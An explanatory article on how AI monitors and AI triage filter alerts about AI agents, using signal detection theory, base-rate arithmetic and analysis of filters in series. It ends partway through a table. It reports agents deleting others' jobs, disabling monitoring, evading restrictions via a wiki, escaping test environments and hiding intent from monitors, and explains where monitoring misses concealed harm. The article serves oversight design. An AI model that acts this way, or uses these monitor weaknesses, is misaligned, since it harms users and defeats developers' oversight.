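# Risks of using AI to triage alerts about other AI systems

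## How alerts about AI agents reach a human reviewer

An AI agent is a language model that repeatedly plans a step, carries it out with software tools and uses the result to plan the next one. The companies that build the most capable models also run them as agents in their own research and engineering. These agents write code, launch experiments and move data, often for hours with nobody watching. Some of their actions are harmful. An agent may delete files without being asked, or use a password it came across to get past an obstacle. Safety researchers also worry about agents that would sabotage work and hide what they had done.

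To catch such behaviour, developers have a second AI model, the monitor, read the record of what an agent did and flag anything that looks harmful. Monitors raise many more flags than people can read, so further automated stages, called AI triage, drop or rank the flags before a few people review what remains. Whether triage loses more harmful cases than it helps people find depends a good deal on how the whole process works.

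### One session, stage by stage

Suppose an engineer asks an agent to free up capacity on a shared computing cluster. The agent lists the running jobs, classifies several hundred as stale and deletes them. Some of the deleted jobs were other people's experiments and were not stale.

The session leaves a transcript of the engineer's request, the agent's written reasoning, and each command and output. A monitor reads the transcript and scores it, and a score above some threshold becomes a flag. Anthropic described its own arrangement in an April 2026 risk update on its model Claude Mythos Preview. One monitor reads only what the agent produced, including its reasoning. Another also reads the prompts, on a sample of the traffic plus everything the first monitor flagged. A flag at this point means the transcript needs a closer look. It does not establish that the agent disobeyed anyone, as OpenAI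 warns customers in *Misalignment monitoring*, the documentation for a similar service.

The flags then go through a triage filter. Anthropic's filter removes common sources of false alarms, which account for the great majority of flags. An AI model then summarises the remaining flags using a method that Anthropic introduced in 2025 to look for misuse of its products. The model summarises each interaction separately, then summarises those summaries, so that a reader sees the overall pattern before the detail. Each week, a researcher reads a few dozen of the most worrying cases and decides what to do with each. If a case looks serious, staff discuss it on the company's internal chat and decide how much to investigate it.

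Mythos Preview twice mass-deleted cluster jobs by mistake. The monitor flagged the exchanges both times, but neither case reached a researcher through the pipeline. Anthropic thinks this was probably because the later stage focuses on the most dangerous kinds of misconduct, and an accidental deletion did not look like one of them. The company would still have wanted to see both cases.

Other developers seem to handle alerts in much the same way. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, 2026) assumed this sequence of flagging, filtering, summarising and limited human audit in its model of a generic developer, which was based on public documents. A session can also fail to reach a reviewer because no monitor scored it. The best monitors are expensive, so developers often run cheap ones broadly and keep strong ones for activity they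 class as high-risk. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) points out that the sorting rules may send dangerous activity to the weaker monitor or exempt it from monitoring altogether. OpenAI's monitors did not catch a security incident that its internal models caused at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, because the monitors were not running on the evaluations involved.

### Review after the fact and approval in advance

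In the example, the jobs were gone before any monitor opened the transcript. Developers call this kind of after-the-fact review offline or asynchronous monitoring. GovAI's *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents* defines it as reviewing actions after they have run, without intercepting them in real time. Stopping the agent at that point does not undo its actions.

Even when a monitor catches an agent's behaviour promptly, the agent can do a lot before anyone stops it. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) describes an OpenAI incident in which an agent found a way to reach an outside chatbot. The monitor flagged the behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, but OpenAI took another two and a half hours to stop the run. Carlucci and colleagues note that when agents write code, the monitor's score may arrive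 after someone has already merged the change into the company's codebase.

The alternative is to hold an action until a person or another AI model approves it. OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, works inside a sandbox, a restricted area where it can read files and run certain commands freely. It needs permission to do anything else. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes a mode in which a separate AI agent grants or refuses that permission. In the paper's illustration of 10,000 actions, 9,280 stay inside the sandbox. The AI reviewer approves 713 of the other 720 and refuses seven. Codex finds a safer route after four of the refusals, so only the other three reach the user.

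Blocking an action prevents harm, which later review cannot do, but the reviewer judges one proposed step at a time. Trębacz and colleagues caution that a model hiding its intent could make a harmful request look benign, or do its damage inside the sandbox, where the reviewer never looks. A monitor that runs afterwards can read the whole session. A false alarm before an action halts legitimate work, while a false alarm afterwards takes up a reviewer's time. Developers combine the approaches. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a classifier that the company added after its models broke into real computer systems during tests. The classifier blocks an attempted escape from a test environment, ends the task and alerts a person.

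### Filters that discard and filters that rank

A discarding filter hides a flag from reviewers, so nobody reads it unless they check the logs. A ranking filter keeps every flag and changes only the order in which reviewers see them. In practice, a low rank can have the same effect as a discard, because a reviewer with time for 50 cases won't reach the 500th.

With a ranked list, reviewers can read further down in a quiet week or when they have an extra member of staff, and anyone can check a random sample from the bottom. A filter that discards alerts cuts at the same place however much time the reviewers have. In a crisis, too many alerts may pass the filter. Pistillo and colleagues imagine an incident that produces 5,000 flags for a team that reads about 50 a week, a backlog of roughly two years. If all 5,000 clear a fixed threshold, the threshold doesn't help the team choose where to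 start, but a good ranking does.

### The four outcomes

A stage that passes or drops cases makes a yes-or-no call on each one, and the case is in truth either harmful or harmless. That gives four outcomes. Take a monitor that reads 10,000 transcripts, ten of them truly harmful (the numbers are invented):

| | Monitor flags it | Monitor lets it go | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truly harmful | 9 hits | 1 miss | 10 |
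| Harmless | 100 false alarms | 9,890 correct rejections | 9,990 |
| Total | 109 | 9,891 | 10,000 |

The base rate is the share of all cases that are harmful, here 10 in 10,000, or 0.1%. The detection rate is the share of harmful cases that the monitor flags, 9 of 10, or 90%. The false-alarm rate is the share of harmless cases that it flags, 100 of 9,990, or about 1%. Precision is the share of flagged cases that are harmful, 9 of 109, or about 8%.

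If about one in 1,000 actions is harmful, a monitor with a 90% detection rate and a 1% false-alarm rate will be wrong in about eleven of every twelve flags. Precision, the share of flags that are correct, depends on how common harmful actions are, whereas the detection rate is calculated from harmful actions alone and the false-alarm rate from harmless actions alone.

Precision is easier to measure than the detection rate. A team can calculate its precision by reading all 109 flags, but to calculate its detection rate it would also have to find the one miss among the 9,891 transcripts that nobody opened. The same table also applies to the triage filter, which can drop some of the nine hits, and to the human reviewer, who can misjudge the ones that arrive.

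### Three risks, and how they may combine

The chain can miss harm without anyone noticing, hide the few real cases among false alarms, and lead people to trust the filter more than they should.

Examples of activity that monitoring missed are hard to find because they become known only if someone later notices them. In September 2026, the technology news site The Next Web described a case that had come to light late. Agents had used a public wiki to share tactics for getting around restrictions, and had set up backup pages when moderators began removing their posts. The activity went on for two months, and OpenAI's monitoring did not surface it.

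Anthropic's search of its past records for models that had reached the open internet shows how rare such cases can be. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*, the search marked 9.2 million transcripts for closer review, more than two million for each of the four models it found.

Human reviewers may trust the AI too much. Psychologists call this automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated verdict, or the absence of an alert, despite contrary evidence. The risk arises here because a reviewer starts from an AI-written summary of a case that an AI filter selected. Carlucci and colleagues describe a similar problem in code review, where the agent's explanation arrives with its code and the reviewer ends up confirming the stated intent instead of judging the code independently. They think more time would not fix this, because even careful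 readers are anchored by the explanation. Reviewers can also make the opposite mistake. Anthropic found that its staff had dismissed some correct flags on faulty training environments (the simulated tasks on which it trains models) as false positives, which left those environments in use for longer than they should have been.

These failures may reinforce one another. When harm is rare, most flags are false, so reviewers learn to expect false alarms and engineers tighten the filter to spare them. A tighter filter drops more real cases. Nobody reads the dropped cases, so the errors go uncorrected and the lack of alerts looks like success. Carlucci and colleagues expect a similar drift, in which teams tired of alerts remove monitoring rules that have never caught anything real while the same reviewers face a growing volume of code. But such a rule may be useless, or it may guard against something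 that has not happened yet, and teams cannot tell which from the record of past flags.

Nobody has shown this happening inside an AI developer. Carlucci and colleagues worked from public documents and had no operational data. As of November 2026, Pistillo and colleagues knew of no published test of the human reviewers who review the monitors' alerts.

### Why developers use AI triage at all

Developers accept these risks because there are too many alerts for people to review. According to Pistillo and colleagues, Anthropic gets roughly 100,000 flags a week, and about 50 reach a person. If each flagged transcript took ten minutes to read, reading them all would take more than 400 people working full time. The problem extends beyond developers. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, written for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) say organisations should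 expect failures as their agents multiply, including oversight that becomes overloaded faster than people can intervene.

A rich company could hire 400 reviewers, but they would spend nearly all their time on harmless transcripts. Some evidence of how such work affects attention comes from coding agents that repeatedly ask users for permission before acting. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* uses the term "approval fatigue" for the point at which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, approve 97% of permission prompts, which the company's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* presents as a sign that manual review can become habitual.

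The 97% is weak evidence on its own, because most commands are harmless and OpenAI's AI reviewer approves about 99% of the requests it gets. A test with commands known to be dangerous gives better evidence. According to Hyrax, a software vendor, people in Anthropic's test stopped 143 of 1,053 such commands, and an AI classifier stopped 937 of the same set. The human rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's stayed level. The gap is very wide, although Anthropic was making the case for its own product, and clicking through prompts is a different job from reading a few dozen selected transcripts a week.

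Frequent interruptions also drive people to switch the safeguard off. Trębacz and colleagues warn that frustrated users give Codex full access to avoid the prompts, or write rules that permit far too much. In OpenAI's internal traffic, they found a sizable minority of users who allowed any command that began with "python". A filter that misses some real cases can therefore help people catch more harm than they would without one, if it keeps them attentive.

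### Hospitals and security teams as comparisons

There is little direct evidence on using AI to triage alerts about AI agents, but hospitals and security operations centers (SOCs) have faced a similar problem for decades. On a ward, bedside monitors sound whenever a heart rate or an oxygen level crosses a limit, and nurses decide which alarms to answer. In a SOC, analysts watch an organisation's computer systems and work through a queue of security alerts that software has already sorted. In both places, machines raise far more alarms than the staff can investigate properly. Most of the alarms need no action, but missing one that does can cause serious harm.

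Hospitals have better data than SOCs on what they miss. Patients do not conceal their condition from the monitor, and misses are often discovered later, when an untreated patient gets worse or a second scan shows the tumour. Researchers can then count what the alarm or the reader missed. Attackers on a computer network imitate ordinary traffic and adapt to the defences they meet, and a break-in may go undiscovered for months, so a SOC's knowledge of its own misses is much less reliable.

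AI agents can resemble either. The agent that deleted the cluster jobs was hiding nothing, and the hospital comparison fits blunders like that. Other cases look more like intrusions. Pistillo and colleagues report that OpenAI's agents have launched deployments with monitoring disabled, and that models increasingly recognise when they are being evaluated and change their behaviour. Carlucci and colleagues acknowledge a similar limit in their analysis of gradual drift. The analysis assumes that people and systems are doing their best under imperfect conditions, so it no longer holds if an agent adapts its behaviour to evade the monitor.

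Some features of AI monitoring have no counterpart in hospitals or SOCs. A monitor can often read the agent's written reasoning, whereas a SOC analyst has to infer an intruder's intentions from traces on the network. But the monitor may also have been built by the same company as the agent, with similar methods, and may share its blind spots. Hospital and SOC studies are much more useful for understanding how people respond to imperfect alarms than for estimating how often an AI monitor will fail to raise one.

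## What signal detection theory says about a single monitor and rare events

The monitor in the earlier table flagged 90% of harmful transcripts and 1% of harmless ones. A lower threshold would have increased both figures. Signal detection theory has separate measures for how well a detector tells harmful cases from harmless ones and how readily it raises an alarm. Engineers developed the theory for radar and other electronic signals in the early 1950s, and the psychologists David Green and John Swets gave it its standard form in a 1966 textbook.

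### Two overlapping curves

Suppose a monitor gives every session a suspicion score. Harmful sessions tend to score higher, but scores vary within both groups. An agent that legitimately replaces expired passwords may score higher than one that steals a password with a plausible excuse. The scores therefore form two overlapping bell-shaped curves, one for harmless sessions and one for harmful ones. The monitor flags sessions that score at or above a threshold called the criterion. The detection rate is the share of harmful sessions it flags, and the false-alarm rate is the share of harmless sessions it flags.

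Discriminability, or d′ ("d-prime"), is the distance between the two peaks in standard deviations. If both curves are normal and equally wide, the two rates are enough to calculate it:

d′ = z(detection rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

The function z turns a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve. For the monitor above, z(0.90) is 1.28 and z(0.01) is −2.33, so d′ is about 3.6. A monitor that guessed at random would have a d′ of zero. The classifier that approves or blocks actions in Claude Code also had a d′ of about 3.6 when Anthropic tested it, missing 17% of 52 dangerous actions from real sessions and blocking 0.4% of ordinary ones.

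Moving the criterion changes both rates but not d′. If the developer raises it until the false-alarm rate is 0.1%, the detection rate falls to 70%. If the developer lowers it until the false-alarm rate is 10%, the detection rate rises to 99%. A plot of all such pairs is the monitor's receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, and reaching a higher curve requires a better monitor.

Researchers often report the area under this curve, which is the chance that a randomly chosen harmful case scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026), in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, tested monitors on attacks that split a harmful task into innocent-looking requests. Monitors that judged the agent's actions reached an area of 0.95. If harmful and harmless scores follow normal curves of equal width, that area corresponds to a d′ of 2.3, and the monitor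 would catch only half of the harmful cases at a false-alarm rate of 1%.

### Where to put the criterion

The best criterion depends on how common harm is and what each kind of error costs. Let p be the base rate. For a session with score x, let H(x) be the height of the harmful curve at that score and N(x) the height of the harmless curve. By Bayes' rule, the chance that the session is harmful is proportional to p × H(x), and the chance that it is harmless is proportional to (1 − p) × N(x). Multiplying the first by the cost of a miss gives the expected cost of letting the session go. Multiplying the second by the cost of a false alarm gives the expected cost of flagging it. Flagging is the cheaper choice when

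H(x) / N(x) > β, where β = [(1 − p) / p] × [cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss]

The left-hand side is the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more likely a harmful session is to produce the score than a harmless one. *Psychological Science Can Improve Diagnostic Decisions* (Swets, Dawes and Monahan, 2000) credits Peterson, Birdsall and Fox (1954) with the general formula, which also includes the benefits of correct decisions.

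β rises as harmful sessions become rarer and falls as misses become worse relative to false alarms. If 1 in 10,000 sessions is harmful and both errors are equally bad, β is 9,999. A monitor with a d′ of 3.6 should then flag only the most extreme scores, and it would catch about 23 of every 100 harmful sessions. If a miss is instead 10,000 times as bad as a false alarm, severity offsets rarity almost exactly and β is about 1. The criterion then sits where the two score distributions cross, with a detection rate of 96% and a false-alarm rate of 3.6%. So the rarity of harm does not by itself justify a strict threshold.

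In a million sessions, that criterion would produce about 35,600 false flags. The formula allows this many because it gives every false alarm the same weight, however many came before. But for a small team of reviewers, the harm from each one rises steeply as they accumulate, since each extra false alarm takes time away from a real case.

People also tend to leave thresholds unchanged when circumstances change. Swets and colleagues describe HIV blood tests whose makers set the thresholds for screening donated blood and kept them when doctors began using the tests to diagnose people. Estimated infection rates ranged from 30 per 100,000 among low-risk donors to 45,000 per 100,000 among visitors to methadone clinics. If the harm from each kind of error stayed constant, the best β would range from about 3,000 for the donors to about 1 for the clinic visitors. An AI developer makes the same mistake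 if it uses one threshold for both routine coding and tests that provoke misbehaviour.

Developers seldom know p or the costs well enough to calculate β. *Back to Basics* (2026), a paper on monitoring untrusted agents, uses a common alternative. It sets the threshold so that only a chosen share of harmless sessions exceeds it, then looks for the monitor with the highest detection rate under that limit. This method requires neither the base rate nor the costs, although any limit still implies a view about how bad a miss is.

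### One million sessions a week

Consider a developer whose agents run 1,000,000 sessions a week, 100 of them harmful. The monitor flags 90 of the 100. It also flags 1% of the 999,900 harmless sessions, which is 9,999. With D for the detection rate and F for the false-alarm rate, Bayes' rule gives the precision:

precision = pD / [pD + (1 − p)F] = 0.00009 / (0.00009 + 0.009999) ≈ 0.9%

That is 90 real cases among 10,089 flags, or one in 112, before any later filter thins them out.

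If the false-alarm rate falls to 0.01% and the detection rate stays at 90%, the monitor raises 90 true flags and about 100 false ones, and precision rises to 47%. But this requires a much better monitor, with a d′ of 5.0. If the developer only raises the criterion on the existing monitor to reach that false-alarm rate, it catches 46 harmful sessions instead of 90. The table shows the existing monitor, which has a d′ of 3.6, at five settings. The last column shows how many times worse than a false alarm a miss would have to be for that setting to be the best one.

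| False-alarm rate | Harmful sessions flagged, of 100 | False flags | Precision | Implied cost of a miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 99 | 99,990 | 0.1% | 66,000 |
| 3.6% | 96 | 35,600 | 0.3% | 10,000 |
| 1% | 90 | 9,999 | 0.9% | 1,500 |
| 0.1% | 70 | 1,000 | 6.5% | 100 |
| 0.01% | 46 | 100 | 31% | 10 |

A developer that chooses the bottom row to reduce its reviewers' workload therefore treats a missed harmful session as no worse than ten wasted reviews. That may be reasonable if the harm is a deleted test file, but it would be hard to defend for sabotage.

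The developer learns very little from the absence of a flag. At the 1% setting, 99.999% of unflagged sessions are harmless, but the figure would still be 99.995% if the monitor missed half of the harmful sessions instead of a tenth. A monitor that never flagged anything would be right about 99.99% of all sessions.

Precision on a benchmark can also mislead. *Positive-Unlabeled Learning for Agent Safety False Alarm Auditing* (2026) reports that 39.4% to 57.9% of alarms from mainstream agent-safety monitors were false. Harmful sessions are usually far more common in test datasets like the ones used there than in ordinary traffic, so the share of false alarms in daily use would be much higher. *AutoMonitor-Bench* (2026) avoids this problem by using the miss rate and the false-alarm rate, and Pramod and colleagues avoid it by reporting the detection rate at a false-alarm rate below 10%. Even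 10% is a lenient limit for a large developer, as the top row of the table shows.

### Axelsson's argument about intrusion detection

Axelsson (2000), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, applied the same arithmetic to software that looks for computer break-ins. Axelsson imagined a site with a couple of dozen users and one security officer, who probably has other duties. The site's computers write 1,000,000 log records a day. Two attempted break-ins a day leave ten records each, so 20 of the million records are signs of an attack. Axelsson also assumed that the officer would not tolerate alarms that were false more than about half the time. Nobody had tested this on security officers, so Axelsson based the assumption on studies of people who run power stations and other industrial plants, which suggested that the officer might tolerate even fewer false alarms.

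Under these assumptions, a detector that catches every attack still needs a false-alarm rate of about 1 in 100,000 for two-thirds of its alarms to be real. At 1 in 1,000, about 2% are real. The detection rate matters much less. Halving the first detector's detection rate lowers its precision, the share of alarms that are real, from two-thirds to a half, while raising its false-alarm rate tenfold lowers precision to a sixth. Axelsson concluded that an intrusion detector's ability to suppress false alarms is what limits its performance. In published tests, several detectors had false-alarm rates between ten and a thousand times too high, although a few came close to the target.

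The argument has held up in computer security. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (Ndichu, Ban and colleagues, 2026) still lists the rarity of real attacks among the main causes of alert fatigue. The same problem occurs outside computing. Swets and colleagues cite an estimate that a luggage scanner that detected 95% of explosives and had a 5% false-alarm rate would, in normal use, have raised five million false alarms for each real one.

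The arithmetic applies to AI agents too, but the conclusion only partly carries over because it depends on a person reading every alarm. If another AI model reads the flags first, a queue in which 1% of cases are real uses computing time but tires nobody, and precision needs to be high only where people take over. Precision is also a poor goal by itself because a developer can always increase it by raising the criterion, and the table shows how much harm then gets through. False alarms limit how useful the flags are to a reviewer, but the number of harmful sessions missed depends on the detection rate.

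The base rate may also differ. Axelsson expected the problem to get worse because logs would grow faster than attacks. With AI agents, the harm comes from the sessions themselves, so the number of harmful sessions may grow roughly in proportion to the total. Accidental damage, such as mistakenly deleting other people's jobs, is probably also more common than break-ins were at Axelsson's hypothetical site.

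### What counts as one case

A false-alarm rate depends on what counts as one case. Axelsson counted ten log records as one event and admitted that this avoided the issue. For an AI agent, a case could be one command, one session or a month of work. The 0.4% false-alarm rate of Anthropic's classifier applies to single actions. If its errors were independent, a harmless session with 100 checked actions would have a 33% chance of at least one false alarm. A monitor that judged whole sessions with the same 0.4% rate would flag far fewer harmless sessions.

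Harm that takes many steps can also be hard to see in small units. In one transcript from Pramod and colleagues, an agent drafts a phishing email at message 14 and commits to sending it at message 25. It then collects passwords, logs in, and sends stolen data to the attacker near message 68. The researchers count a flag as timely only if it falls between the first harmful commitment and the completion of the overall goal. By this standard, every monitor they tested did poorly on attacks that split up the task. A detection rate for whole sessions can therefore include flags that came too late to prevent the harm.

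Repeated flags on the same agent can be stronger evidence of harm than a single flag. Each flag from the example monitor multiplies the odds of harm by 90, the detection rate divided by the false-alarm rate. One flag raises the probability of harm from 0.01% to 0.9%, a second raises it to 45%, and a third to 99%. This assumes that an agent is harmful in all its sessions or in none, and that the monitor's errors are independent. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* proposes "waiting-time policies" as a compromise between acting on every signal, which is costly, and ignoring them all.

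The monitor's errors are unlikely to be independent, though. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly treated the user as having agreed to it. It could easily make the same mistake about the next command in that session. A harmless agent with unusual duties may trigger a false alarm every week. Waiting for a pattern of flags also cannot prevent a single irreversible act.

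### Where the model fits badly

Real score distributions often differ in width. Swets (1986), in *Form of Empirical ROCs in Discrimination and Diagnostic Tasks*, found that straight lines fitted ROC curves well on axes scaled to the normal distribution, but that the slopes varied. If the widths were equal, the slope would always be 1. When it isn't 1, d′ changes with the criterion, so a value from one setting doesn't predict the rates at another. This makes the bottom row of the table the least secure, because it depends on the extreme tail of the harmless curve, which few tests reach. Anthropic used 10,000 real actions to measure false alarms, and at a rate of 0.01%, a sample that size would contain about one false alarm.

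The base rate is uncertain too, because developers can count only the harm they find. According to IT Brief Australia, OpenAI monitored tens of millions of internal coding sessions over five months, and about 1,000 triggered moderate-severity alerts, many of which came from deliberate tests. That count includes false alarms and leaves out whatever the monitor missed. If the base rate in the worked example were 1 in 100,000, precision would fall to 0.09% and the best β would be ten times higher.

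Even after a case is found, it may be hard to label, because whether a deletion was harmful can depend on what the user meant, and reviewers disagree about such things. Swets and colleagues warn that a detector looks more accurate than it is if its own output is used to help decide which cases count as positive. They add that cases with a firm diagnosis tend to be the easy ones. The 52 dangerous actions in Anthropic's test came from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it later, so the test includes none that everyone missed. The test is also small, and nine misses in 52 are compatible with a true miss rate anywhere from about 9% to 30%.

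The assumption most likely to fail is that harmful cases come from one stable distribution. The same classifier missed only 5.7% of 1,000 synthetic attempts to steal data, which puts its d′ at 4.2 instead of 3.6. For misconduct that nobody has anticipated, d′ could be close to zero. *Hodoscope* (2026) describes a tool that compares groups of agents and picks out unusual behaviour without a list of what to look for. Researchers used it to discover that agents could recover the answers to a coding benchmark from leftover version history, which inflated the scores of five models.

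Axelsson reported a similar weakness in tests of intrusion detectors for DARPA, the US military research agency. Detection rates fell sharply on attacks that were new to the detectors, but false-alarm rates did not rise to match, so a team tracking only false alarms would have missed the problem. An agent that conceals its actions makes this worse by pushing its scores towards the curve for harmless actions. A d′ calculated from past cases then overstates what the monitor can catch.

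## What happens when filters are placed in series

When a monitor flags a harmful session, nobody has caught it yet. The triage filter still has to keep the flag, and a reviewer has to open it and recognise what it shows. A failure at any of these points has the same result as a miss by the monitor. If reviewers open every flag they receive, the end-to-end detection rate is a product of three rates:

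end-to-end detection rate = P(flagged, if harmful) × P(kept, if harmful and flagged) × P(recognised, if harmful, flagged and kept)

The second and third rates are conditional: they apply only to harmful sessions that passed the earlier stages. A filter's score on a general set of harmful sessions can be the wrong number to use, because the filter receives only sessions that a monitor has already flagged. The product of the rates can't exceed the lowest rate, and it shrinks quickly as stages accumulate. If five stages each pass on 90% of the harmful sessions they receive, 59% get through all five.

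### Where 100 harmful sessions go

The example monitor reads a million sessions each week and flags 90 of the 100 harmful ones, along with 9,999 harmless ones. Suppose a triage filter keeps 80% of the true flags and 5% of the false ones. That leaves 72 true flags and about 500 false ones, so precision rises from 0.9% to about 13%, but the filter discards 18 harmful sessions that the monitor had flagged.

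The developer could have shortened the queue by raising the monitor's criterion instead of adding a filter, but at the criterion that produces only 500 false flags, the monitor would catch 62 harmful sessions, ten fewer than the monitor and filter together. The filter does better because it adds a second judgement instead of requiring a higher score on the first.

Suppose reviewers recognise 80% of the harmful cases they open. The table shows what happens to the 100 harmful sessions if reviewers read 50 cases picked at random, the top 50 from a perfect ranking, or all 572.

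| | 50 at random | Top 50, perfect ranking | All 572 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor misses | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Filter drops | 18 | 18 | 18 |
| Nobody opens | 66 | 22 | 0 |
| Reviewer misjudges | 1 | 10 | 14 |
| Caught | 5 | 40 | 58 |

If reviewers pick sessions at random, two-thirds of the harmful ones sit unopened in a queue meant to hold the important cases. That is more than twice as many as the monitor and the filter lose together. Hiring better reviewers would hardly help, because even reviewers who recognized every harmful session they opened would catch six instead of five.

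No real ranking is perfect. If the filter's scores follow normal curves of equal width, its two rates correspond to a d′ of about 2.5. Reviewers who read the 50 monitor flags that the filter scored highest would then see about 31 harmful sessions and recognise 25. A stricter filter that passed on only those 50 would give the same result. Although it would drop 59 of the monitor's 90 true flags, reviewers would catch five times as many harmful sessions as they do by sampling 50 of the 572 flags that the looser filter passes. This advantage depends entirely on reviewers being limited to 50 flags. If they had time to read all 572, they would catch 58 harmful sessions.

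### When stages miss the same cases

Developers will often know how each stage performs alone but not how the stages perform together. Multiplying the separate detection rates to estimate the combined rate assumes that misses at different stages are independent. *Aggregating multiple test results to improve medical decision-making* (Böttcher, D’Orsogna and Chou, 2025) gives the limits for medical tests when that assumption fails. When every test must be positive, the combined detection rate is at most that of the weakest test. With n tests, it is at least the sum of the separate rates minus (n − 1), or zero if that is negative.

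If three stages in series would separately catch 90%, 80% and 80% of all harmful sessions, together they catch between 50% and 80%. The combined rate is lowest when no two stages miss the same session, because the losses of 10, 20 and 20 percentage points then add up. It is highest when the misses overlap as much as possible, because a session that both the monitor and the filter would miss is lost only once. If the stages are independent, the rate is about 58%.

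When filters tend to miss the same cases, a chain of them detects more than multiplying their detection rates would suggest. Böttcher and colleagues measured this effect in nine rapid antibody tests for COVID-19. Among people who had been infected, those who tested positive on one test were about 40% more likely than the group as a whole to test positive on another. If two such tests each detected 60% of infections, both would be positive for about 51% of infections, whereas multiplication predicts 36%.

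A higher overall catch rate can hide a low rate for one kind of harm. Suppose half of the harmful sessions are blatant and half are concealed. The three stages catch 99%, 98% and 95% of the blatant ones, and 81%, 62% and 65% of the concealed ones, so their average rates are still 90%, 80% and 80%. If errors are independent within each half, the chain catches 92% of the blatant sessions and 33% of the concealed ones. Overall it catches 62%, slightly more than the 58% for independent stages, but it misses two-thirds of the concealed sessions, which safety researchers worry about most. Anthropic's filter dropped both accidental mass deletions of cluster jobs, which shows how a conditional rate can be low for one kind of harm whatever the average is.

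Shared errors also matter for harmless sessions. A filter that marks 5% of all harmless sessions as suspicious might mark far more than 5% of those the monitor has already flagged, since both models can flag an innocent password reset for the same reason. In the worst case, the filter would keep all 9,999 false flags and save the reviewers no work. A developer can find out how often the models in its own pipeline share errors only by testing the stages together.

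### Letting any one monitor escalate

A developer can also run monitors in parallel and escalate whatever any of them flags. A harmful session then gets through only if every monitor misses it. With two independent monitors, the detection rate is

1 − (1 − D₁)(1 − D₂)

where D₁ and D₂ are the separate detection rates. Take the example monitor and a second one that flags 80% of all harmful sessions and 5% of all harmless ones. Together they catch 98%, compared with 72% if both have to agree. But they also raise about 59,500 false flags a week, compared with 500.

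Shared misses are harmful in this arrangement. If the second monitor misses every session that the first one misses, the pair catches 90%, the same as the first monitor alone. *A review of methods for the analysis of diagnostic tests* (Fanshawe, Nicholson and colleagues, 2024) gives a medical example in which doctors repeated a stool test for bowel cancer. The first test detected nine of ten cancers. If the errors had been independent, counting a positive result on either test should have raised detection to 99%. But the second test missed the same cancer as the first, so detection stayed at 90%, while 48 more of the 1,299 people without cancer got a positive result. Ten cancers are too few to give a reliable rate, but the example shows that a second test can add false alarms without detecting any more cancers.

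The series arrangement is much cheaper to run. Its second model reads only the 10,089 flagged transcripts, so the developer can use a slower, more capable model there. A second monitor that looks for what the first one missed has to read the other 989,911.

Developers can use different rules for different monitors. A monitor that seldom raises false alarms could escalate directly to a person, while noisier monitors could escalate only when they raise an alert together. Böttcher and colleagues calculated how combinations of three COVID-19 antigen tests would perform under similar rules. Each test alone detected between 68% and 75% of infections. Accepting a positive from any of them would detect 97.5%, with 1.3% false positives. Accepting a positive from the most specific test alone, or from the other two together, would detect 84.6%, with almost no false positives. These figures assume that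 the tests' errors are independent, which the researchers caution may not hold.

### What the reviewer gains from the filter

The filter in the example raises the share of harmful cases in the reviewer's queue about fourteenfold. A reviewer who opens 50 unfiltered flags a week sees a harmful session about once every two weeks. With the filter, the same reviewer sees about six a week. A reviewer who recognizes 80% of harmful sessions would therefore catch five a week instead of one every three weeks, even after accounting for the 18 sessions that the filter dropped.

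If reviewers pick flags at random and always recognise 80% of harmful cases, the filter helps them when they have time to review fewer than about 8,070 flags a week, which is 80% of what the monitor produces. If they have time for more, the unfiltered queue is better. Anthropic's researchers read a few dozen cases a week, so the argument for some kind of triage is very strong for a team of that size.

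The calculation favors the unfiltered queue because it assumes that reviewers' recognition rate stays the same however many false alarms they read. Long runs of false alarms can cause alarm fatigue, in which people respond more slowly or less carefully. People also tend to miss more when what they are looking for is rare, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. If a developer paid for enough reviewers to read all 10,089 flags, but their recognition rate fell below 64%, they would catch fewer than the 58 harmful sessions that reviewers catch behind the filter with a recognition rate of 80%. Triage could therefore reduce total misses even when staff time is unlimited, although experiments are needed to measure how far recognition would fall.

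The filter removes the easy false alarms first, so the 500 that remain are harmless sessions that two models flagged as harmful. *Human–AI Collaboration in Automated X-Ray Screening* describes a similar change for screeners, arguing that as automation advances, fewer operators carry more responsibility for harder final decisions. A reviewer might recognise 80% of harmful cases in a mixed queue but fewer in a queue of close calls, which would make the gain smaller than fourteenfold. But the gain would have to be far smaller to cancel the benefit for a team that can read only 50 cases.

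### An alarm and a person as one detector

A developer therefore cannot choose a good threshold by studying the monitor alone. Sorkin and Woods (1985) made this argument in *Systems with Human Monitors* about alarms in aircraft cockpits, power-plant control rooms and automated factories. They treated the alarm and the operator as a single detection system. Both receive noisy evidence about the same process, and the noise is partly shared. The alarm applies its criterion first, and the alerted operator can then examine the evidence and confirm or reject the alarm.

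Designers usually set an alarm to best balance its own detections and false alarms. Sorkin and Woods showed that this setting does not give the best performance for the alarm and its operator together. Combined performance depends heavily on how the operator responds to the alarm, which depends on how much other work the operator has. Sorkin and Woods concluded that designers could gain a great deal by adjusting the alarm to that workload.

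The table shows how large the difference can be in the running example, using five monitor settings with the same triage filter. In each case, reviewers recognise 80% of the harmful cases they open. The last two columns give the number of harmful sessions caught out of 100.

| Monitor's false-alarm rate | Flags left after the filter | Caught if people read 50 at random | Caught if people read them all |
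|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5,080 | 0.6 | 63 |
| 3.6% | 1,860 | 1.7 | 62 |
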